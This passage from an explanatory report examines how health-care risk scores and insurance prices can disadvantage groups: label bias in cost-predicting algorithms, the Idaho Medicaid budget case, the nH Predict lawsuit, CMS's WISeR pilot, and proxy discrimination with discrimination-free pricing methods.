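Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model had a different target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None used race. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
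|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of prediction target almost doubled the Black share of the group but made much less difference to the group's avoidable costs. A hospital that switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions would therefore lose little if it aimed to prevent hospital stays, though it would miss more of the patients with the highest total costs.

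Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million privately insured patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained the model to predict an index that combined health with cost, using the same predictors and statistical method. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

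New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, telling it to show that an algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies the algorithm as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that the regulators called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone had intended them. UnitedHealth replied that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". The reply was accurate, but the hospital was using the score to choose patients for care.

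According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Congress asked a federal research agency in 2020 to review health care algorithms based on race and ethnicity. The algorithm in the hospital study did not use race or ethnicity.

### Algorithms now in use

The original study covered one hospital and one product. The manufacturer's national data remove most of the concern about relying on a single hospital. It is harder to establish whether the findings apply to other products, but those products probably have similar problems. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

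Outsiders can seldom test commercial algorithms, because the companies that sell them keep the details private. Researchers have therefore repeatedly used an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which imitates the hospital's records without identifying anyone. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used the hospital study to test a method of detecting label bias from a small sample. The method compares how hard it is for a model to learn the patterns in each group's data. With 1,024 patients, it detected a marked difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used the artificial data to test a way of searching for groups whose scores are wrong. Such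 work can improve auditing tools, but it can't show how today's commercial algorithms perform.

Some health systems now predict outcomes other than cost, such as UC Davis Health, which predicts hospital stays and emergency visits. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes models that predict non-emergency use of acute care, tested on 10 million Medicaid patients. The best model was three times as likely as a standard one to identify at-risk patients, with no more false alarms. These outcomes are closer than cost to what care managers hope to prevent, but models that predict them can still miss people who avoid hospitals altogether.

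A risk score can be unfair even when it predicts death, which is hard to miscount. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses models that exclude race to predict hospital stays and deaths. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* cites an unpublished analysis suggesting that the models too rarely identify Black veterans as at high risk of dying within a year. Age has the most influence on that prediction, and Black veterans tend to die younger, so the model may underestimate their risk. The problem would then be how the model uses its predictors rather than the outcome it predicts.

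Diagnoses can be biased labels too, since someone has to see a doctor to get one. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, a 2026 audit of the rules that states use to identify medically frail adults, found that they miss most adults with functional disabilities. The gaps were wider for Black, Native American and rural patients. Changes that narrowed the racial gaps included broader diagnostic criteria and data sharing between health providers.

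*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) tested for this problem by training one model on recorded diabetes diagnoses and another on blood test results. Each model could send 10 percent of the participants without a recorded diagnosis for testing. The model trained on diagnoses found 32 percent of the non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, and the model trained on blood tests found 89 percent. Both models found the same share among white participants.

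The second model did this by selecting 74 percent of the non-white participants, compared with 26 percent for the first. Under either model, about 3 percent of the non-white participants selected had undiagnosed diabetes, barely more than the 2.6 percent among all non-white participants without a diagnosis. So the second model was hardly better than the first at identifying which non-white participants had diabetes. It found more cases mainly because it selected more people for testing from a group in which undiagnosed diabetes was almost four times as common as among white participants.

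The remedy in the hospital study replaced cost with a count of recorded conditions. If doctors had missed more illness in Black patients, who made fewer outpatient visits, that count would also understate their needs.

### When more data makes the choice worse

A hospital with no good measure of need may have to keep predicting cost. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving the model every available fact about each patient can make it better at predicting cost but worse at finding patients who need care.

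Suppose a model knows only how many illnesses people have and predicts $18,000 for both Ann and Beth. Adding last year's spending changes the predictions to $20,000 for Ann and $16,000 for Beth, which is more accurate. But if missed appointments have left Beth slightly sicker than Ann, the new predictions rank Beth lower even though she needs more care.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a full model that uses an extra predictor and a smaller one that does not, both trained on cost. If their average squared errors are measured against true need, then

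*full model's error − smaller model's error ≥ −2 × C*

where *C* is the average covariance between the full model's prediction and true need, among patients who are alike on the other predictors. *C* is negative if the prediction tends to rise as need falls. The right side is then positive, so the full model must do worse. For a single extra predictor with a linear effect, this gives a simple rule: leave it out if, among otherwise similar patients, it goes with higher cost but lower need, or the reverse.

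If cost differs from need only by random noise, more information generally helps predict need. Past spending can help too, if it mainly reflects how severe someone's illness is. But while a hospital can calculate how a predictor relates to cost, it usually has to make assumptions about how that predictor relates to need.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the artificial hospital data by training two models to predict cost. One used 150 predictors, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. For any number of places, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. Because the smaller model left out both past costs and personal characteristics, the test does not show which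 of them made the larger model's selections worse.

Sometimes adding a predictor, rather than removing one, reduces a disparity. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a risk score that relied on family history of disease, which is less complete in Black patients' records. Adding race made the score more accurate for Black participants and raised the proportion of Black people in the higher-risk half from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. The poor data were in a predictor, not in the label as in the hospital study.

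### The sickest patients and the patients a programme can help

Choosing patients by need assumes that the people who need the most care will also benefit most from the programme. The Camden Coalition tested this assumption in Camden, New Jersey. It looked for hospital patients who had an earlier admission in the past six months, two or more chronic conditions, and other difficulties such as homelessness or addiction. People who met these criteria made up less than half a percent of the city's population but accounted for 11 percent of its hospital spending. After patients went home, nurses, social workers and health workers visited them, took them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

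J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States* describes a randomised trial of the programme in 800 patients, run by Amy Finkelstein, Joseph Doyle and colleagues. Half received the programme, which gave them an average of 7.6 home visits, and half received ordinary care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3 percent of the programme group had been readmitted, compared with 61.7 percent of the others. Allowing for chance, the result rules out a reduction in readmissions of more than about six percentage points.

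The share of patients who spent time in hospital fell by almost the same amount in the programme as under ordinary care. Everyone in the programme had been in hospital during the six months before enrolling, and about 62 percent returned during the six months after, a fall of 38 percentage points. Without the comparison group, that fall would have made the programme look very successful.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10 percent chance of a hospital stay in any six months, regardless of what happened before. About 100 of them go into hospital between January and June. Only about ten of those 100 will go in again between July and December, even if nobody helps them. A programme that enrolled the 100 in July could appear to have prevented 90 percent of their hospital stays. *Digital health tools and point solutions* warns that companies selling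 health programmes can make the same mistake by enrolling people who have just had a heart attack and taking credit for their lower bills a year later.

A well-calibrated prediction already allows for this fall, so it is a better guide to future costs than last year's bills. But it still measures risk, whereas a programme needs to know its own effect:

*benefit = risk without the programme − risk with it*

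A nurse might be able to cut one patient's risk of a hospital stay from 80 to 75 percent and another's from 40 to 20 percent. A ranking by risk puts the first patient ahead, but helping patients like the second would prevent four times as many stays.

Despite the Camden result, care management can work. In earlier trials, programmes that helped Medicare patients after they left hospital cut readmissions by 15 to 45 percent, though most of those patients had simpler needs. The Camden programme also had some benefits that readmissions do not measure. It increased the share of patients receiving food assistance by about five percentage points, and a later paper listed by J-PAL found that it improved care coordination.

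Some patients may have gained more than others. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and linked greater participation to fewer readmissions. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the researchers had to estimate which patients in the comparison group would have taken part if they had been offered the programme. Some of the researchers also worked for the Camden Coalition. If they are right, a hospital could prevent more readmissions by favouring patients who are likely to take part. But that could exclude people without a phone or a stable home, whom the Camden staff found hard to reach quickly.

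The distinction between need and benefit also matters in the hospital study. The rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent shows who would get places if the hospital chose by sickness, but not how much anyone's health would improve. The health benefit could be larger than the study implies, because a nurse who gets Beth to her appointments may achieve more than one who joins Ann's existing team of specialists. It could also be smaller if the main obstacle is something a nurse can't change, such as Beth's working hours.

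Some programmes already try to consider how much patients could benefit. *Pharmacoinformatics-enabled Interventions Improved Care Coordination and Identified Pharmacy-Related Safety Issues* describes a Medicare Advantage programme that set its cutoff according to members' potential benefit, their risk and the number of care managers. Estimating that benefit reliably requires comparing people who got the help with similar people who did not. Since places are limited, a hospital could hold a lottery among patients near the cutoff and compare the results. It would probably need to pool data with other hospitals, because the Camden trial took more than three years to recruit 800 patients and was still too small to show which of them benefited.

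## What happens when a prediction limits a patient's coverage?

A patient who misses a place in a care-management programme still has ordinary coverage. A wrong prediction can do more direct harm when an insurer or public programme uses it to limit what it pays for someone's care or to decide when to stop paying.

Suppose a formula predicts that two disabled people will each need $40,000 of support next year, but one turns out to need $30,000 and the other $50,000. A health plan that receives $80,000 for the pair can pay for all of their support. If each person instead has a separate limit of $40,000, the first leaves $10,000 unspent and the second goes without $10,000 of support. The formula is right on average, but separate limits prevent one person's surplus from covering the other's shortfall.

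### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support at home for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. Each year an assessor records how much help a person needs with things like eating and dressing. A spreadsheet used to turn the answers into a budget, the most that person could spend on services that year.

Eppink (2023), in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, describes how a state employee built the formula by using statistical software to predict people's future spending from their assessments and past spending. Eppink was the participants' lawyer. The formula was a sum, much like Medicare's:

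*budget = starting amount + amounts for each of the person's characteristics and needs*

One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the budget to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

The state revised the formula in July 2011. The starting amount had been $54,965.65, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in the case. The new, lower starting amount did not necessarily reduce budgets, because the state had also added amounts for people's living situations and changed other weights. But it had stopped counting the need for help with moving around, and many budgets fell sharply that autumn.

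The budget of Matthew S., a 40-year-old man, fell from $52,000 to $34,000. Christie Mathwig's fell by 21 percent, which would have ended the 24-hour help she relied on to take her medicines and get out in an emergency. The state's notices gave the new budget without explaining why it was lower. When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the new figure, the state's lawyers replied that the system was a trade secret.

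### What the court found

Participants sued in January 2012 and soon obtained the spreadsheet. *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 ruling by Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes the problems with the data behind it. The state started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total.

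The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result. A sample that large limits errors due to chance, but it can still mislead if the missing records differ from the rest. The state's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented. Winmill added that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

State officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants, or hundreds of people, too little. They had never checked how many budgets were inadequate, so the true share could have been higher or lower. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. The two people with $40,000 limits spend an average of $35,000, which is also under their limits, but one of them is still $10,000 short.

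Before the state abolished the process, staff reviewed individual budgets and raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. This suggests that human review corrected many mistakes. The percentage doesn't apply to all budgets, because people with the most reason to complain were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process, and the courts treated these Medicaid benefits as property. To decide what process the state owed, Winmill weighed the participants' interest in their benefits, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of extra safeguards, and their cost to the state. He ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily.

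The appeal process could not make up for this. Officials raised a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase in writing. People who lost the first review got no explanation. They could not use the assessment booklet at a hearing, even though a difference of a few points in its scores could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Nearly 39 percent had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state did not pay anyone to help them appeal.

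Winmill ordered the state to produce plans to improve and regularly test the formula, define its standard for raising budgets, let participants use the booklet in appeals, and make sure each of them had someone suitable to help. He did not ban the formula or require it to be perfect. In the meantime, an injunction kept earlier budgets in place. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* gives the plaintiffs' side's estimate of the value of extending the injunction to all participants.

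### A replacement that never arrived

The parties settled, and the state agreed to finish a fair new system by 2020. The state chose another commercial assessment, whose publisher sold the assessors' manual online for $130 but wanted to keep it from participants. The court ruled in 2023 that using the assessment while withholding the manual would be unconstitutional, and upheld that decision in 2024.

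According to Eppink, early data also suggested that the new budgets would meet the needs of 23 percent of people in one group only "somewhat", and those of another 23 percent "not at all". The state blames the plaintiffs' lawyers for part of the delay. In an account published in January by the Idaho Legislature (2026), the state said it had been on track to introduce the new model in June 2022 when the lawyers raised new concerns.

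In November 2024, the U.S. District Court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out a settlement. In September 2025, consultants were still presenting the process for choosing a new assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The lawsuit protected people from cuts for years but has done much less to produce a better formula.

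### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed the nH Predict model to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. The model compares the patient with earlier patients and produces a target discharge date. Even an accurate average is a poor deadline for an individual patient. If similar patients stay 17 days on average, some will be ready to leave after 10 and others will need 30.

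The families of Gene Lokken and another deceased patient sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Lokken, 91, had broken his leg and ankle in a fall at home. His family alleges that his Medicare Advantage plan stopped paying for his care while he still needed it, leaving them to pay $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew the model was often wrong but set targets to keep employees from departing from its predictions, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025).

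UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as "a guide". InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* describes a contrary investigation by the news organisation STAT, which reported that managers wanted clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the model predicted. For a single 20-day stay, that allows less than five hours either way. If the target applied to the average across many patients, staff could vary individual stays more, but they would have to offset stays longer than predicted with shorter ones.

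In February 2025, the court dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The contract claim is based on plan documents that said clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* treats the order as a sign that such lawsuits are making progress.

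UnitedHealth later asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The plaintiffs objected in August that the request came more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

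### What a 90 percent error rate means

The plaintiffs' best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. They base this figure on appeals, alleging that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90 percent of the time.

Suppose a plan uses the model for 1,000 patients and stops paying early for 200 of them. Twenty appeal and 18 win. The reversal rate is 90 percent, but the reversals make up only 9 percent of the denials and 1.8 percent of all the cases. The appeals don't show how many of the other 180 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate overstates the share of all denials that were wrong. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, so counting only reversals misses some mistakes. A reversal can also reflect new medical evidence rather than a bad prediction.

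The pattern is similar nationally. KFF's analysis of insurers' reports to CMS found that Medicare Advantage plans refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, or 6.4 percent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals. Plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed refusals, or just under one in ten of all refusals.

A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate of how many are wrong, because it does not depend on who appeals. The health department's inspector general took such a sample from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 90 percent, but across 3.2 million refusals a year it would mean more than 400,000 wrong ones. The sample covered many kinds of care, so it cannot show how accurate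 nH Predict is.

### Who gains from an early cutoff

If a nursing facility costs $400 a day, a plan paid by capitation saves $4,000 by ending a stay ten days early. If one in ten patients appeals and wins, the plan still saves an average of $3,600 per patient. A patient who has just left hospital may get only two days' notice that payment will stop, and has to risk a large bill to stay during the appeal.

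The plan also has a reason to be careful, because it usually has to pay for the second stay if a patient goes home too soon and returns to hospital. Some patients remain in nursing facilities longer than they need to, so a shorter stay isn't always worse. But the plan does not bear the full burden when a patient recovers slowly or a relative gives up work to provide care.

A Senate investigation published in 2024 found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, refused 22.7 percent of requests for post-hospital care in 2022, up from 10.9 percent in 2020. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account but isn't enough to show that the model caused the additional refusals.

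### Rules on AI in coverage decisions

Since January 2024, a CMS rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including their medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan refuses coverage because care isn't medically necessary, a doctor or another suitable professional has to review the decision. The rule took effect after Lokken's plan stopped paying.

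In guidance that year, CMS explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end payment because of the prediction alone. If the model predicts 17 days, the plan has to check on day 17 whether this patient still meets Medicare's criteria. The rule can be hard to enforce, because a reviewer can sign off on the model's date without thinking much about the patient. Records of how often reviewers depart from the prediction would help reveal this.

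California has had a similar law since January 2025. It requires AI tools to account for the patient's own circumstances and leaves decisions about medical necessity to doctors and other licensed professionals. Several other states have passed related laws, but such state laws generally do not bind Medicare Advantage plans because federal law overrides them.

### WISeR brings AI review to traditional Medicare

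Doctors in traditional Medicare have rarely needed approval before treating a patient. That changed in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, when CMS began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Private companies, which CMS encourages to use AI, now review requests for treatments such as skin substitutes and steroid injections for back pain. The companies judge whether the treatment meets Medicare's coverage rules and do not predict how much the patient will cost.

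The companies still gain when Medicare spends less. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they receive a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, takes away a company's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and reduces its pay for poor quality scores. But the appeal penalty will do little if as few patients appeal as in Medicare Advantage.

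CMS justifies the trial by arguing that traditional Medicare pays for each service, which rewards doctors for providing too many. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted. Yaver (2026) argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that the trial has instead created administrative barriers and delayed critical care.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the effects of WISeR, Medicare's prior-authorization pilot, in JAMA in October. They compared the six trial states with the rest of the country, using health records from 2024 to June 2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the trial states had 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted treatments.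 Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) reports that the use of treatments outside the trial did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The data also included patients who were not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

The study cannot show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. It also can't separate treatments that were refused from those that were delayed or that doctors stopped requesting. The drop was largest in the first three months, when the companies were struggling to process requests. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.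 CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health, which covers Washington.

In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the government's records of the trial. Cohen (2026) writes for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records contain reports of harm to patients. Such reports can show problems in particular cases, but not how often they occurred.

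Congress could still end the WISeR trial before its planned finish in December 2031. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the trial, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the trial running and expires on 11 December 2026.

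## Can a price discriminate if the model never sees race or sex?

An insurer can leave race and sex out of its model and still charge people according to them, because other variables in its data can act as proxies for both. Lawyers and actuaries call this proxy discrimination. It can happen even when the model's predictions are correct on average. The ACA's community rating leaves few variables that could act as proxies in the plans it covers, so in American health insurance the problem matters most for short-term plans and other products that insurers may price by predicted health.

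### How a district stands in for a group

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. Members of the high-cost group each cost $2,000 a year, members of the low-cost group each cost $1,000, and nothing else affects anyone's costs. The population lives in two equally large districts, North and South. The high-cost group makes up 80 percent of North and 20 percent of South. A model given only a person's district predicts that district's average cost, so the insurer charges $1,800 in North and $1,200 in South.

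The $600 difference between North and South comes entirely from who lives in each, because living in North doesn't make anyone's care more expensive. A member of the low-cost group in North pays $800 more than their care costs, and a member of the high-cost group in South pays $800 less. On average, the high-cost group pays $1,680 and the low-cost group $1,320, even though the insurer never recorded anyone's group.

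Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, count a practice that hurts a protected group as proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link to the group. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have relatives with those cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. The higher price may also fall mainly on Black customers, but membership is not a proxy for race if it would predict claims just as well once the model accounted for race. By this test, the districts are a proxy, because they predict nothing once the model accounts for each person's group.

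*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) explains that proxy discrimination occurs only if the protected trait affects expected costs and the other variables carry information about the trait. If either condition is missing, leaving the trait out of the model is enough to prevent it.

### Why better models find more proxies

An insurer could stop using the district, but Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing obvious proxies does little to keep machine learning from finding others. A human underwriter usually has some idea of why a variable should matter, so a regulator can check the variables most likely to be proxies. A learning algorithm searches all the data it is given. If group membership predicts claims but is missing from the data, the algorithm will use patterns that reveal membership because they improve its predictions, even if no one intended it to.

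Suppose the insurer buys shopping data. In both districts, 80 percent of the high-cost group and 20 percent of the low-cost group use a certain store. In North, 94 percent of the store's customers belong to the high-cost group, and the insurer charges them $1,941. In South, people who don't shop there pay $1,059. The gap between the two groups' average premiums grows from $360 to $529. With enough variables like this, premiums would approach $2,000 for the high-cost group and $1,000 for the low-cost group, much as if the insurer had asked everyone which group they belonged to.

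More data can also reduce the problem, depending on why the trait predicts cost. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Once sensors in the car measure how someone drives, the model gains less from guessing their sex. But the gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness in almost everyone who has it, and no other fact about a person replaces that information. A model that can't use the test result will predict costs more accurately when it has more clues to that result, such as visits to a support group's website.

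Most traits predict risk for a mixture of reasons. Women, for example, live longer than men partly because of biology, partly because of habits an insurer could measure, such as smoking, and probably partly for social reasons that are hard to measure. Prince and Schwarcz therefore think it is very difficult to tell in advance how much a particular model will rely on proxies.

### The discrimination-free price

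Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose a remedy that sounds backwards. The insurer uses the protected trait to build its model, then averages it out of the price:

*price = cost if in group A × weight of A + cost if in group B × weight of B*

The costs can depend on everything else the insurer is allowed to use. The weights must be the same for every customer, and the simplest choice is to weight each group by its share of all customers.

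A model that leaves out the trait in effect uses this formula too, but its weights change with the customer's other characteristics. The high-cost group's weight is 80 percent in North, for a price of $1,800, and 20 percent in South, for a price of $1,200. With a fixed weight of one half for each group, the price is $1,500 in both districts.

The method keeps whatever a variable predicts in its own right. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on smokers, in which women claim more than men and 85 percent of smokers are women, against 30 percent of non-smokers. The table shows claims per 100 people:

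| | Women | Men | Price ignoring sex | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 24.1 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Non-smokers | 21.4 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 18.4 |

If the insurer ignores sex, smokers pay 30 percent more than non-smokers, largely because most smokers are women. Under the discrimination-free price, smokers pay 9 percent more, which is closer to the difference smoking makes among people of the same sex. Women's share of the total bill falls from 47.8 to 45.7 percent.

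The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor had described essentially the same procedure in 2011. Lindholm and colleagues added a mathematical definition of proxy discrimination and a way to correct the total, because the new prices may not add up to the insurer's costs. In the smoking example, the prices would cover about 111 of the 112 claims. Raising the weight for women from 44.8 to 48.3 percent makes up the difference.

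### What the method costs

The biggest practical obstacle is that the insurer needs to know the race or sex of the people whose records it used to build the model, even though customers don't have to state either to get a quote. Many insurers have never collected data on race, and customers may not trust them with it. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) offers a method for insurers that know the trait for only some of their customers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) extends the approach to data in which each person's trait is disguised to protect their privacy.

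The discrimination-free price also predicts each person's costs less accurately. In *What is fair?* (2024), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues simulate health costs that rise with age and are higher for women between 20 and 40. The average squared error is 100 for a model that uses sex, 197 for one that ignores it, and 218 for the discrimination-free price. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from ignoring sex, and removing the proxy effect adds a little more.

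A less accurate price can lead to adverse selection. Suppose one insurer charges $1,500 in both districts and a rival charges by district. The rival can attract everyone in South with a price of $1,200. The first insurer keeps North, where people cost $1,800 on average, and loses $300 on each of them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to apply the rule to every insurer. Even then, members of the low-cost group would pay $500 more than they cost, and some might go without insurance.

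Several later papers change the method. Araiza Iturria and colleagues (2024) separate the ways a trait can affect a price, so that a regulator could allow some and forbid others. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to combine the adjustments for several protected traits, such as race and sex, into a single price.

### Equal prices and equal accuracy

The discrimination-free price restricts how an insurer calculates a premium. Many people would instead judge fairness by the result, asking whether the groups pay the same on average. A stricter version of this test, which computer scientists call demographic parity, requires the distribution of prices to be the same in each group.

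In the example with two districts, charging everyone $1,500 satisfies both standards, but the two standards often conflict. Lindholm and colleagues describe an insurer whose male customers are ten years older than its female customers on average. Expected claims depend only on age, so age isn't a proxy for sex and the insurer has no reason to guess anyone's sex. Men still pay more on average because they are older. The insurer could equalise the averages by ignoring age or by adjusting it for sex, for example by pricing a 45-year-old man and a 35-year-old woman as if both were 40. The first method discards a legitimate predictor, and the second openly treats men and women differently.

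A model can also use a proxy when both groups pay the same average price. Suppose everyone costs at least $1,000, a chronic illness adds $600, and membership of group A adds $1,000. The groups are equally large, but 20 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B have the illness. A model that sees only the illness uses it as a sign of group membership. It predicts $1,800 for everybody, because ill people are less likely to be in group A, which exactly offsets the cost of the illness. The discrimination-free price is $2,100 for ill people and $1,500 for healthy people. Group B then pays $1,980 on average and group A $1,620, so removing the proxy raises prices for the group that costs less. Anyone who expects the method to help a disadvantaged group should first check whether it would raise or lower that group's premiums.

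Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, raise a further objection to requiring equal prices. If age and sex are correlated among one company's customers but not among another's, only the second company may use age, so two insurers could face different rules for selling the same policy. But customers and journalists can understand the equal-price standard and check it without seeing the model.

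A rule of equal accuracy would require each group's average premium to match its average cost. Zink and Rose impose this condition on payments to health plans when they correct the formula for underpaid groups. If the insurer can vary its prices only by district, the condition has a strange effect:

| Rule | Price in North | Price in South | High-cost group's average | Low-cost group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
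| Ignore group membership | $1,800 | $1,200 | $1,680 | $1,320 |
| Discrimination-free price | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Match each group's average cost | $2,333 | $667 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

To match both groups' average costs, the insurer has to set the districts' prices further apart than the costs of any two residents. A member of the low-cost group who lives in North then pays $2,333 for $1,000 of care. A patient can gain when a government pays the higher amount to their plan, but loses when they have to pay it themselves.

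Computer scientists also use two stricter forms of equal accuracy. Equalised odds requires people with the same claims to face the same range of prices in each group, and predictive parity requires people who pay the same price to have the same range of claims in each group. Lindholm and colleagues show that even their example with age can fail both, if men's claims vary more widely than women's around the same average. Insurers may find a standard based on averages easier to meet. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) develops one in which premiums match average claims within each group at every price level. It applies to sensitive characteristics that insurers may lawfully use in their prices, such as a real risk factor strongly correlated with sex.

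Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) study these trade-offs more generally in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, where an insurer sorts customers into price classes and then moves money between the classes. Charging everyone in the two districts exactly what they cost would require one class for each group, so a person's premium would reveal their group. With a single class, premiums would reveal nothing about group, but each would be $500 away from the person's cost. Pricing by district falls between the two, with premiums $320 away from cost on average. Hansen and colleagues prove that if a regulator requires the classes to be more alike than a certain threshold, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They also show that two sets of classes can look equally mixed and still need very different price distortions to achieve the same result for a protected group, so a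 regulator who checks only the mix of people in each class could misjudge what a fairness rule will cost.

### Testing for bias without data on race

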